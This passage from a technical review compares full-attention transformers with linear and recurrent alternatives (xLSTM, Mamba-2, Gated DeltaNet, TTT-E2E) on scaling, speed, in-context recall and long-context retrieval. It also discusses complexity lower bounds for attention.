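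The extrapolated rows also conflict with the operation counts. At 16K context, the fits pair an 8-billion-parameter transformer with $9.2\times10^{21}$ operations and 109 billion tokens, or about 85 billion operations per token. The cost formula gives about 61 billion for the Llama 3 model of that size. Each power law summarized a few nearby budgets well, but two simple power laws fitted over a hundredfold range don't capture how attention's share of the cost falls as models grow.

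The over-training exponents are weak evidence that the gap narrows. The transformer's exponent is 0.001 to 0.003 higher at every ratio for which both models have a value. About 0.001 of that difference would appear even if xLSTM always needed the same fraction of the transformer's compute to reach a given loss, because the model with the lower loss is closer to the unavoidable loss and its curve flattens sooner. If the whole difference persisted, the transformer would need tens of thousands of times more compute to close a 3% gap in loss at a difference of 0.003, and more than ten trillion times more at 0.001. Exponents rounded to three decimals are too imprecise to distinguish these cases.

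The part of xLSTM's lead that comes from using less compute than attention must shrink as models grow, because at a fixed context length attention takes up a smaller share of the compute in larger models. If that is xLSTM's only advantage, its lead in ordinary pretraining will nearly disappear in very large models and survive mainly in long-context training. If xLSTM also learns more per token, the lead could persist, but these runs can't show whether it would, because their compute-optimal models stop at about 3 billion parameters. Within the measured range, xLSTM stayed ahead throughout and showed nothing like the steep decline of the old LSTM.

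### Speed with a 16K prompt

Beck and colleagues also measured how fast the models run on a single GPU with one conversation at a time. With a 16K-token prompt, xLSTM took 30–50% less time to produce its first token than a transformer of the same size. Based on operation counts, the expected savings are about 24% for the largest models and 48% for the smallest, so most of this speed-up is expected from dropping attention.

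After the first token, the time per token rose with prompt length for the transformers and stayed constant for xLSTM. Beck and colleagues report that with a 16K prompt, the xLSTM with 7 billion parameters generated each token faster than the transformer with 160 million. This is weak evidence about the architectures, because the transformer's software must have added a large overhead. At two bytes per number, the small transformer has to read about 0.3 gigabytes of weights and 0.6 gigabytes of cache for each token, and the large xLSTM nearly 14 gigabytes of weights. If memory traffic limits generation, as the researchers assume, the small transformer should have been about 15 times faster. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise inference exhaustively.

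The recurrent layer takes constant time per token because its state never grows. But the study includes no long-context tasks, so it doesn't show how much an xLSTM can retrieve from a 16K-token prompt.

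## Linear models that pass standard benchmarks but fail to recall short passages

Before the xLSTM study, researchers at Nvidia tested linear models of similar size on retrieval. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. One was a transformer, and the other two, Mamba and Mamba-2, were linear models. The researchers then repeated the comparison between the transformer and Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens. All the models trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens.

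The linear models matched or beat the transformer on five benchmarks of common sense and school science. After 3.5 trillion training tokens, Mamba-2 averaged 70.6% and the transformer 68.1%. The linear models started far behind on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. With 1.1 trillion training tokens and five worked examples in the prompt, the transformer scored 46.3% and Mamba-2 scored 29.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With 3.5 trillion tokens, the transformer scored 50.1% and Mamba-2 48.7%. The longer runs also used a larger batch and three times the learning rate, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement.

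In the phone-book test, the model reads a list of names and numbers, then has to give one person's number. Waleffe and colleagues found that the linear models struggled with this however much data they were trained on. In its usual form, MMLU also requires a little lookup, because the model has to answer with the letter that the prompt attached to the right option. Mamba-2 apparently learned that short lookup between 1.1 and 3.5 trillion training tokens, but it did not learn the longer phone-book lookup.

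Waleffe and colleagues also trained a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 full-attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. After 3.5 trillion tokens, it beat the transformer on all 12 standard benchmarks, by 2.65 points on average. A version extended to 128K tokens answered phone-book questions perfectly even when the book had more than 150K tokens, so four full-attention layers were enough to fix the lookup failure. On 23 long-context tasks, the extended hybrids matched or slightly beat the transformer on average, though they had difficulty with three tasks that required combining several documents.

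### Matched models in 64 training runs

Waleffe and colleagues used the same training settings for every architecture, which could have favored one design over another. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tuned each architecture separately, in 64 training runs at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The code and results became public in 2025, and the full write-up appeared in November 2026. Sixty of the runs used 1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, a filtered web corpus partly rewritten by language models. The other four, all transformers of the smallest size, used 2 trillion.

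A single 8B run cost roughly $100,000, so Allen-Zhu trained each configuration at the two or three best learning rates from a wider search instead of repeating runs with different random seeds. The plain transformer, which follows the Llama design, was a strong baseline. At 8B it scored 2.5 points higher on ten benchmarks than the transformer Nvidia trained on the same data with the same budget.

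The linear models used three designs: Mamba-2, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. Allen-Zhu improved gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet by shrinking a large output gate and using the saved parameters elsewhere in the layer, and called the new versions GLA5 and GDN2. (GDN2 is unrelated to the Gated DeltaNet-2 of Hatamizadeh and colleagues.) Models of all three designs had recurrent states of the same size, divided their parameters between recurrent and feed-forward layers in the same way, and were trained on the same batches of data.

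Every architecture trained with and without Canon layers, which give each token direct access to its closest neighbours. A Canon layer adds to the vector $h_t$ at position $t$ a learned weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{j=0}^{3}w_j\odot h_{t-j}$$

Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, and the model should continue with "B". The model first has to record at B's position that A came just before. A later layer can then find B by looking for A. A transformer without Canon layers uses attention for both steps. Canon layers do the first step directly and add less than 0.2% to the parameters. Allen-Zhu added them to a transformer, limited its position encoding to a quarter of each attention head, and called the result LlamaCanon.

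The table gives the 8B results. The benchmark average covers 13 tests of knowledge and common sense, and a lower perplexity means a lower loss. The last two columns are averages over tasks that require the model to use text in its prompt. JRT consists of questions about short passages. BabiLong hides simple statements in up to 4K tokens of irrelevant text.

| Model, 8B | Benchmark average | WikiText perplexity | JRT | BabiLong |
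|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66.9 | 9.60 | 64.7 | 51.3 |
| LlamaCanon | 67.7 | 9.19 | 64.8 | 55.3 |
| Mamba-2 | 67.3 | 9.36 | 61.4 | 39.2 |
| Mamba-2 with Canon | 67.2 | 9.32 | 60.4 | 42.3 |
| GLA5 | 67.6 | 9.47 | 61.0 | 44.8 |
| GLA5 with Canon | 68.0 | 9.22 | 61.7 | 42.2 |
| GDN2 | 68.0 | 9.38 | 61.3 | 42.7 |
| GDN2 with Canon | 68.2 | 9.20 | 62.1 | 44.8 |

The plain transformer and LlamaCanon both beat every linear model in the last two columns. In the first two, all six linear models had a better benchmark average and lower perplexity than the plain transformer, and the best one also beat LlamaCanon on the benchmark average. From those two columns alone, a researcher would conclude that linear models had caught up with full attention or overtaken it, as Beck and colleagues found for xLSTM's loss.

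Knowledge benchmarks mostly test what a model stored in its weights during training, and linear models store knowledge well. In earlier experiments with small models, Allen-Zhu found that linear models with Canon stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter than transformers. This strength can offset a weakness in using the prompt when scores for the two are averaged.

### Five birth years in unrelated text

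JRT and BabiLong also require reading comprehension or reasoning, so Allen-Zhu designed a test with as little of either as possible. The prompt contains five statements of the form "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]", with random names and five different years between 1950 and 2009. $L$ tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separate the statements. The prompt then asks for the first person's birth year. The model needs no outside knowledge. Guessing among the five years would be right 20% of the time.

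The question is about the first person because a model could get the fifth person's year right by copying the year nearest the question, without matching the name.

With no text in between ($L=0$), all 24 configurations trained on 1 trillion tokens answered 99.1–100% of 1,000 questions correctly. Every model could therefore do the task, and any decline at larger $L$ comes from the added text. The 8B models scored as follows.

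| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.5–100% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2K | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4K | 94.6% (LlamaCanon) | at most 50.2% |

These figures may slightly overstate the linear models' recall, since some correct answers could be lucky guesses. If a model guessed at random among the five years whenever it couldn't recall the right one, a score of 68.2% would mean that it recalled the year in about 60% of cases, and 50.2% would mean about 38%. Four thousand tokens is only about six pages of text.

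Standard benchmarks predicted recall poorly for two 8B checkpoints trained at the same learning rate. GDN2 with Canon averaged 67.9 on the 13 benchmarks, and LlamaCanon averaged 67.1. With 2K tokens of unrelated text, however, the same GDN2 model recalled the right year 68.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for LlamaCanon.

### From 1.3 to 8 billion parameters

Larger linear models did better overall. With 500 unrelated tokens, the weakest linear model scored 72.5% at 1.3B parameters and 94.9% at 8B. The results at 2K tokens are less regular. The table lists them alongside three other things that changed with model size.

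| | 1.3B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLA5 with Canon, 2K unrelated tokens | 48.3% | 71.4% | 66.6% |
| GDN2 with Canon, 2K unrelated tokens | 47.9% | 54.9% | 68.2% |
| Training context of the linear models | 16K | 12K | 4K |
| Training tokens per parameter | about 770 | about 330 | about 125 |
| Numbers in the state, per layer | 0.52M | 0.79M | 1.05M |

GDN2 improved at each step, while GLA5 improved sharply up to 3B and then declined. The best score of any linear model at this length, 73.3%, also came from a model smaller than 8B. Each test had 1,000 questions, so chance in which questions were chosen is unlikely to explain a drop of almost five points. The drop might come from differences between individual training runs, the shorter training context, or the smaller amount of data per parameter. The runs can't separate these explanations, so they support the claim that recall improves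 with size but don't give a reliable rate of improvement.

GDN2 had no consistent lead over GLA5 in this test, even though Gated DeltaNet's delta rule lets it correct a single stored association, which should help with recall. Their training losses were also almost identical once both had Canon layers. Allen-Zhu suspects that the delta rule had mostly been helping the model access the last few tokens.

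Full attention can also fail on this task when the prompt exceeds the training length. With 4K unrelated tokens, the plain 1.3B transformer scored 39.8%, while LlamaCanon of the same size scored 93.1%. The transformers had trained on 4,096 tokens, and the five statements and the question push the prompt past that limit. At 5K, the plain transformers scored between 0 and 2.6%. The keys and values of the right statement were still in the cache, but the position encoding had reached distances that did not occur in training. Linear models have no explicit position encoding and declined more gradually, so the best of them beat the plain transformers at 5K and 6K. Results at 500 and 2K tokens are a cleaner measure of recall because those lengths are well inside every model's training context.

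Being able to look up a fact also doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. Allen-Zhu gave the models three people's birth years and three statements that each said another person was born in the same year as one of them, then asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Without any unrelated text, only the 8B transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage with 500 unrelated tokens. At this scale, the two-step question is too hard to use for ranking architectures.

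### Why artificial needles miss the gap

The most common retrieval test asks a model to find a "needle" hidden in a long text. In the version Allen-Zhu used, the needle is a sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for [word] is: 7392041." With about 500 tokens of text, all 24 configurations scored at least 99.4%. On the easiest variant, the 8B Mamba-2 and GDN2 models scored 100% at 8K tokens, twice their training context.

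A recurrent layer sets how strongly to write each token when the token arrives, usually long before any question. A seven-digit magic number stands out from the surrounding text, so the gates can learn to write such tokens strongly and fade everything else slowly. A birth year in an ordinary sentence doesn't stand out this way. A high needle score, even at lengths up to 128K, therefore shows only that a model can retain one conspicuous item.

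An experiment on phone books supports this explanation. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested the 8B Mamba-2 model that Waleffe and colleagues released, along with a 7.3B Mamba-2 model for code. They put the word "target" in front of the entry the model would need. This more than doubled the 8B model's accuracy on long phone books. The wording of an artificial needle contains a similar label.

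### Capacity or learning

The obvious explanation for poor recall is that the state is too small. In Allen-Zhu's 8B linear models, each layer's state has 256 × 4,096 = 1,048,576 numbers, the same as in the largest xLSTM described earlier. The matching transformer has the shape of Llama 3.1 8B, whose KV cache grows by 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per layer with every token. The two memories are equal in size when the context reaches

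$$\frac{256\times 4096}{2\times 8\times 128}=512\ \text{tokens}$$

The gap in recall begins to show at almost exactly this point, which makes a shortage of memory look like the cause. At 4K tokens, the transformer's cache is eight times as large as the linear model's state.

Theory points the same way, up to a point. As Allen-Zhu recounts, Jelassi and colleagues proved in *Repeat After Me* (2024) that a model with a fixed-size state is limited in how much text it can copy. The core of such a bound is a counting argument. A memory of $b$ bits can be in at most $2^b$ different states, while there are $V^n$ possible texts of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$. If

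$$n>\frac{b}{\log_2 V}$$

there are more texts than states, so at least two texts leave the model in the same state. From then on it must treat them identically, and it can't reproduce both.

Allen-Zhu's 8B models, however, are very far from this limit. Their 32 layers, each storing about a million two-byte numbers, can hold 537 million bits. A random token from their vocabulary of 128,256 carries about 17 bits. By this argument alone, copying becomes impossible only beyond about 32 million random tokens, more than 7,000 times the length of the 4K test. The five birth years contain about 30 bits in total, and the names add perhaps a few dozen bits each.

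A real layer can't use its memory nearly as efficiently as the counting argument allows, because it reads the state by multiplying it with a query. Each of the 32 heads in a GLA5 or GDN2 layer has keys of length 128, so at most 128 keys can be mutually orthogonal. When a head stores more than that, either older entries have to fade or entries interfere with each other, well before the state reaches the capacity given by the counting argument.

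Arora and colleagues had offered two further explanations in 2024. *Zoology* attributed poor recall to layers that mix tokens in a way that depends too little on the input. *Just Read Twice* argued that limited memory forces a recurrent model to select what to keep before it processes the question. Repeating the prompt gives the model another chance to keep the relevant information, because the question now comes before the second copy of the text.

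Allen-Zhu argues that memory size is unlikely to be the problem in the birth-year test, because five names and years take up little of the state. The remaining explanation is that linear models have difficulty learning what to keep. A linear model has to learn to retain those five pairs while it processes unrelated text, whereas a transformer keeps every token without having to learn to do so.

The argument is strong against the crude claim that the facts don't fit, but weaker against the explanation in *Just Read Twice*. The model has no information that only birth years will matter, and 2K tokens of Wikipedia contain many other facts a question could be about. Storing them all might crowd the 128 directions in each head, even though five facts alone would not. In that case, recall fails both because memory is limited and because the model must therefore select which facts to keep.

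The improvement with size could reflect larger memory, though Allen-Zhu reads it as a sign of slow learning. Between 1.3B and 8B, the state in each layer doubled and the number of layers rose from 24 to 32, so total recurrent memory grew by a factor of 2.7. Training models of one size with several state sizes would separate these two explanations more directly.

Yarden and colleagues came closer to isolating selection by putting the question before the phone book. Mamba-2 then has to store only one number, so capacity should hardly matter, but it still did much worse than transformers. To find out why, they examined the gate that controls both how strongly a Mamba-2 layer writes a token to its state and how much of the old state it clears.

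They ran the model on the same phone book with and without the word "target", and recorded the gate values at the ten digits of the right number. When they copied the values from the labelled version into the unlabelled one, accuracy rose almost to the labelled level. Copying in the other direction lowered it to the unlabelled level. Multiplying the gates at those ten tokens by a well-chosen constant brought accuracy close to 100%. The state could therefore hold the number, and the rest of the model could read it out, if the gates opened at the right tokens.

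The gates opened too late in the network. Each layer computes its gates from the token's current representation, which takes several layers to pick up information about the question. With the label, a simple classifier could tell the right entry from the others after one or two layers. Without it, the classifier needed almost ten layers to reach its best performance, and the gates reflected the difference only some layers later. Many of the layers whose state updates matter most for retrieval come before that point.

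This mechanism can't fully explain the birth-year test, where the question comes last and no token can be identified as relevant in advance. The experiment also covers only two Mamba-2 models. But it shows that a large linear model can fail at recall even with ample memory, which makes the learning explanation more credible in general.

Overall, the evidence suggests that poor selection is the immediate cause of failure at 500 to 4K tokens, and that state size limits recall at greater lengths. If so, better gates or different training data could improve short-range recall without a larger state. More of the same training looks less promising. Waleffe and colleagues' Mamba-2 still failed the phone-book test after training on 3.5 trillion tokens, though Allen-Zhu doesn't rule out that 10 trillion would be enough to fix recall within 4K.

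### Lower bounds on time and on memory

Theorists have also tried to prove that no method can do the same job as full attention with much less computation. *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) showed that computing attention, even approximately, takes quadratic time unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) showed that an algorithm can approximate attention closely in almost linear time when the numbers in the queries and keys are small enough, but that no algorithm can do so in substantially less than quadratic time when they are somewhat larger, assuming SETH.

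SETH concerns a logic problem called $k$-SAT: given a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables, each involving at most $k$ variables, decide whether some assignment satisfies them all. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. According to SETH, no algorithm can reduce the exponent by the same fixed fraction for every $k$. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that takes far fewer steps once $n$ is large enough. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), this refutes both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis.

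The assumption behind both quadratic lower bounds on attention has therefore failed, but as Fortnow points out, the consequences of a failed hypothesis may still be true. One consequence of SETH concerns the orthogonal vectors problem, which is closely related to attention. The problem is to decide whether two lists of $n$ vectors of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each list, that never have a 1 in the same place. The simple method compares every vector in one list with every vector in the other, much as attention compares every query with every key. With suitable scaling, attention could pick out such a pair.

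*Edit Distance Approximation* (2026) gives the corresponding conjecture, the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis: for any fixed $\delta>0$, no algorithm solves the problem in time $n^{2-\delta}$ when the length of the vectors is a large enough multiple of $\log n$. This assumption is weaker than SETH, so it could be true even if SETH is false. In that case, a lower bound on attention that needs only this hypothesis would still hold.

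Its status is uncertain, however, and the fates of similar conjectures give little reason for confidence in it. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports that AI also refuted two standard conjectures about polynomial-time problems. One held that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of $n$ numbers takes essentially quadratic time. Anthropic's algorithm does it in time proportional to $n^{1.9992}$.

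Neither result makes attention faster in practice. At a million tokens, reducing $n^2$ operations to $n^{1.9992}$ would save about 1%, before overhead. The new algorithm for $k$-SAT is even further from practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

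The memory bounds rest on a counting argument, so they don't depend on any conjecture about running time. If two texts leave a model in the same state, its later output cannot depend on which one it processed, however fast it runs. A faster algorithm for attention would not remove this limit from recurrent layers, but it would reduce the compute that full attention needs and so weaken one of the reasons for replacing it.

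### A 64-token window that passes short tests

Some researchers avoid training a linear model from scratch by converting an existing transformer. They replace its attention layers with linear attention, sometimes combined with a short sliding window, and train the result on a relatively small amount of text. *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve such methods with the much simpler approach of restricting every attention layer in the original model to the first four tokens and the most recent ones, without further training. The first four tokens matter because transformers learn to direct unneeded attention to them, and performance collapses when the model can no longer attend to them.

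With a window of 64 tokens, including those four, the restricted models kept 99.0% of the originals' average score on six short benchmarks and 93.2% on MMLU alone. The best converted models, made with a method called QRWKV6, kept 99.1% and 92.4%. One of the 11 restricted models, QwQ-32B, has identical scores with the window and with full attention on all six benchmarks, which looks like an error. Leaving it out lowers the restricted models' averages only slightly, to 98.9% and 92.5%.

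These models had lost direct access to nearly all earlier text, though some of it still reached them indirectly, from layer to layer. Their scores barely fell on five of the six benchmarks, so keeping 99% of the score on such tests is very weak evidence about a converted model's memory.

The recall failure did appear in longer tests. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues limited Llama 3.1 8B to an attention window of 256 tokens and tested it on 4K-token prompts. It scored 19.6% on the hardest of three needle tests, compared with 99.8% for full attention, and averaged 15% on five BabiLong tasks, compared with 60%. LoLCATs, a conversion method that combines linear attention with a 256-token window, scored 2.2% on the needle test and averaged 3% on the BabiLong tasks.

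Needle tests expose a weakness in these converted models, unlike in Allen-Zhu's linear models. LoLCATs trains on only 40 million tokens after the conversion, while Allen-Zhu's models trained on 1 trillion from the start. A linear model apparently needs substantial training to retain even a conspicuous sentence, so the poor scores of briefly trained conversions are weak evidence of what a linear model can learn from scratch.

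The study's title also somewhat overstates the results. On all 20 BabiLong tasks at 8K tokens, a converted Qwen2.5 7B model scored 48.4%, while the original model with a 512-token window scored 43.6%. On LongBench, which has more realistic long-document tasks, a converted 32B model scored 27.3% and the windowed version 17.4%. Neither approach came close to full attention on RULER's retrieval and tracking tasks, where the five original models scored 98–100%, the windowed models at most 26.7%, and the converted models at most 19.3%.

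## Loss and retrieval as context grows from 8K to 128K tokens

Most of the models compared so far trained on contexts of 16K tokens or less. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) compares seven designs as context grows from 8K to 128K tokens, measuring both loss and retrieval. Five of them have no full-attention layers, including the paper's own method, TTT-E2E, which stores context by changing its weights.

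### A model that trains on its own prompt

TTT-E2E starts from a transformer in which every attention layer has a sliding window of 8K tokens. It reads text in chunks of 1K tokens. After each chunk, it compares its predictions with the tokens that came next and adjusts some of its weights to make those tokens more likely, which a model normally does only in training.

$$W_i=W_{i-1}-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{chunk }i}\nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

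$W_i$ is the weights after chunk $i$, $b$ is the number of tokens in a chunk, $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The model predicts the next chunk with the new weights, so text that has left the window can still influence predictions through the changes it caused in the weights.

Only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network change. Each block in that quarter also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, so that a new text doesn't overwrite what the model learned in training. Tandon and colleagues made all the feed-forward layers narrower to keep the parameter count equal to the baselines'.

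The starting weights $W_0$ need special training because ordinary training optimizes them to predict well without updates. During training, TTT-E2E processes each text as it would a prompt, updating the weights after every chunk. It then adjusts $W_0$ to lower the average loss during this process, which requires calculating how a change in $W_0$ would have affected all the later updates. In a toy experiment with 128-token texts, a small model without attention layers hardly benefited from updates when it started from ordinary weights, but it came close to full attention when it started from weights trained this way.

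The changing weights act as a very large recurrent state. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives dimensions for the 3B model that work out to 346 million numbers. This state and the cache for the 8K window together take about 4 gigabytes at any context length. The matching transformer doesn't share keys and values between heads, and its KV cache reaches 43 gigabytes at 128K.

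### Six baselines, four of them limited to 8K windows

The designs differ in how text more than 8K tokens back can reach a prediction.

| Model | Attention layers | Route for more distant text |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | full in every layer | KV cache of all tokens |
| Sliding window | 8K window in every layer | only indirectly, from layer to layer |
| 5:1 hybrid | five 8K-window layers for each full-attention layer | full attention in every sixth layer |
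| Mamba-2 | 8K windows | recurrent state |
| Gated DeltaNet | 8K windows | recurrent state |
| TTT-KVB | 8K windows | small networks that learn to map keys to values |
| TTT-E2E | 8K windows | updated feed-forward weights |

The Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet baselines are therefore hybrids of recurrent layers and sliding windows, with no full attention. They differ from both the linear models of the previous section and the hybrids that keep a few full-attention layers, so their results don't apply directly to either. TTT-KVB, an earlier form of test-time training, belongs with these two baselines. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that this kind of layer is a learned form of linear attention.

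The models came in five sizes, from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters (which the researchers call 3B). Tandon and colleagues pretrained them on 8K-token sequences from DCLM, the web collection used in the xLSTM study, after discarding every document shorter than 8K tokens. This filtering removes one weakness of the xLSTM comparison, in which much of the distant text came from unrelated documents. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of each 3B model on books at each context length (8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K tokens) and measured loss on other books.

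In pretraining, the window was as long as the text, so attention could reach every earlier token and the recurrent layers didn't have to store information on their own. They needed to do so only during fine-tuning, which added just 5% to the number of training tokens, or about 8 billion for the 3B models. The researchers also searched for a good fine-tuning learning rate only with full attention, which probably favours that baseline a little.

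### Loss at each context length

Tandon and colleagues trained 3B models on 164 billion tokens and plotted each model's loss minus that of full attention at all five context lengths, but they did not print the values. TTT-E2E's loss was lower than full attention's by about the same amount at every length. The other designs got worse relative to full attention as context grew, and the model with only sliding-window attention was the worst at 128K.

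*Learning Long Context at Inference*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares losses averaged over the five context lengths. Full attention's loss was 0.015 higher than TTT-E2E's, and the losses of Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet were "still 0.03 higher". The 0.03 could be relative to either full attention or TTT-E2E, so these two models' average gap to full attention was either 0.03 or 0.015. The gaps were larger at 128K than at 8K, which the averages don't show.

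A test at 8K alone could have favored the efficient models. Among the 760-million-parameter models, full attention had a loss of 2.827 after pretraining, compared with 2.809 for Gated DeltaNet and 2.805 for TTT-E2E. At that length, the 8K windows cover the whole text, so Gated DeltaNet can attend to all of it, as full attention does, and also has a recurrent state.

The four baselines without full attention had higher loss at 128K than at 32K. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to noisier fine-tuning at longer contexts. A batch of 2 million tokens contains about 240 sequences of 8K tokens but only about 15 of 128K, so the weight updates vary more from batch to batch with longer sequences. Full attention and the 5:1 hybrid gained enough from the additional text to make up for the noise.

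If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, a lead of 0.015 at a loss of about 2.5 is equivalent to roughly 13% more training compute. TTT-E2E increases training time by far more than that. *Learning Long Context at Inference* reports that it trained 3.4 times more slowly than full attention at 8K and 1.2 times faster at 128K. About 95% of the tokens are in 8K sequences, so these timings imply that a whole training run takes nearly three times as long. Tandon and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to missing software, because standard fast attention code can't compute gradients of gradients.

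The evidence for a speed advantage in use is stronger. TTT-E2E needed about 25 milliseconds per 1,000 tokens of prompt at every length, while full attention went from 12 milliseconds at 8K to 70 at 128K. If the rise is linear, full attention is faster up to about 35K tokens. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, a blog post about the work, puts the speed-up at 35 times for 2 million tokens and reports "no wall" in the scaling trends. However, the published losses stop at 128K, so they don't show how well the model would predict at 2 million tokens.

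### A lead that begins before the first update

Among the models fine-tuned at 32K and at 128K, only TTT-E2E had lower loss than full attention at every token position. But most of its lead came from early tokens, and near the end of the context its loss was almost equal to that of full attention.

If TTT-E2E has much lower loss than full attention at the start of the text and nearly the same loss at the end, full attention's loss must have fallen further, so full attention gained more from additional context. Tandon and colleagues are right that the two designs scale alike when loss is averaged over the whole context, but that average combines the benefit of using distant text with TTT-E2E's early advantage, which does not depend on distant text.

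TTT-E2E already leads full attention in the first 1K tokens, before its first update. The TTT-E2E paper's explanation is that full attention's weights have to work for every position in a long text, while TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to work for the next chunk, because later updates will adapt them. This would also explain why the curves for the 32K models nearly meet at position 32K, while TTT-E2E still has a clear lead there in the 128K models. Fine-tuning on longer texts would make the task of full attention's fixed weights harder, so TTT-E2E's lead would extend further into the text.

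Lee and colleagues read values off the published chart for the first 8K positions, where the window still covers all the preceding text. Growth in TTT-E2E's lead over that range would be evidence that it learns more from context than attention does, but they found that the lead stayed roughly constant. They also point out that TTT-E2E has about 52% more memory per text at 8K in this comparison, since it has both a full cache and the changing weights. Values read off a chart are imprecise, and Lee and colleagues are promoting a rival method that periodically reprocesses recent text to improve its KV cache. But their reading agrees with what Tandon and colleagues themselves reported about the first 1K tokens.

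An experiment with full attention also suggests that most of TTT-E2E's lead is a general benefit of training with updates, which full attention could have as well. Adding the updates to a 760M model whose attention covered the whole 8K context lowered its loss by 0.018, slightly more than the 3B model's average lead of 0.015. Without the updates, the altered architecture was no better than an ordinary transformer. The evidence about memory is narrower but still impressive. With the updates, a model limited to 8K windows loses little or none of this general benefit by 128K.

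### More parameters and more training tokens

Tandon and colleagues also varied training compute by training all five model sizes at about 20 tokens per parameter and by training the 760M model on up to five times its usual 15 billion tokens. For each run, they compared TTT-E2E and Gated DeltaNet with full attention at 8K after pretraining and on books at 32K after fine-tuning.

TTT-E2E had a large advantage over full attention in small training runs, but the advantage shrank as compute increased. This decline mostly levelled off at about 760 million parameters when model size was scaled, and at about 48 billion tokens when training data was scaled. Gated DeltaNet followed the same trend. Beyond 760 million parameters, the advantage still shrank slightly, but the researchers expect this decline to disappear in larger models.

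They offer two explanations. TTT-E2E and Gated DeltaNet may respond to compute in the same way because both have a fixed-size memory. Or the transformer might need a certain amount of training before it performs well, so that the other models' early advantage reflects a weak baseline. They describe the transformer's weakness at low compute as widely known, citing the 2020 and 2022 scaling-law studies. Those studies offer little support, since the earlier one found transformers ahead of LSTMs and the later one trained only transformers. The second explanation could still be correct for current recurrent layers.

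These results show that extrapolating from small experiments can mislead. A researcher who stopped at 350 million parameters would have overestimated the advantage over full attention, and one who extended the early decline in a straight line would have wrongly predicted that full attention would soon pull ahead.

The levelling-off supports only a modest extrapolation. The evidence for it comes from two model sizes above 760 million parameters and, for training length, from runs between 48 and 75 billion tokens. Even the 75-billion-token run used about 100 tokens per parameter, far below the ratio for small released models. By the $6ND$ estimate, which leaves out attention, the largest 3B run took about $2.7\times10^{21}$ operations, and Meta's 405B model took more than 10,000 times as many. If the lead of 0.015 shrank by 0.002 with each doubling of model size, it would disappear at around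 500 billion parameters. A decline that slow would be hard to see between 1.3 and 2.7 billion.

Choices unrelated to architecture also shift the results by similar amounts. Switching from the Llama 2 to the Llama 3 tokenizer increased the 3B model's advantage by about 0.01. With an older web corpus, SlimPajama, the advantage kept declining slightly beyond 48 billion tokens. Normalising queries and keys lowered the loss of the 760M Gated DeltaNet model by 0.005 at 8K and 0.008 at 32K. The data are good evidence that these designs stay within a few hundredths of full attention's loss up to 3B, but they are not precise enough to show which would have the lower loss at 300B.

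### Passkeys inside and outside the window

Retrieval gave a much clearer result. Tandon and colleagues ran the passkey test, a needle test in which the hidden item is a number, on the 3B models they had fine-tuned at 128K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 5:1 hybrid | 100% | 93% | 88% | 69% | 21% |
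| Sliding window | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Mamba-2 | 99% | 49% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| TTT-KVB | 98% | 43% | 22% | 10% | 1% |
| TTT-E2E | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| *8K ÷ prompt length* | *100%* | *50%* | *25%* | *12.5%* | *6%* |

The last row is the chance that the passkey falls within the final 8K tokens if it is equally likely to be anywhere in the prompt. The models without full attention score almost exactly that. They apparently answered correctly when the passkey was in the window and failed when it wasn't, so neither recurrent layers nor TTT-E2E's updates added measurable retrieval beyond the window. Stacked windows didn't extend retrieval either, although 32 layers with 8K windows could in principle pass information across 256K tokens.

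Results were similar on a harder variant, in which the model has to find a number in ordinary prose. The sliding-window model, Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet, TTT-KVB and TTT-E2E each scored 43% at 16K and 5% at 128K. These matching scores suggest that all five answered the same prompts correctly, namely those with the number within reach.

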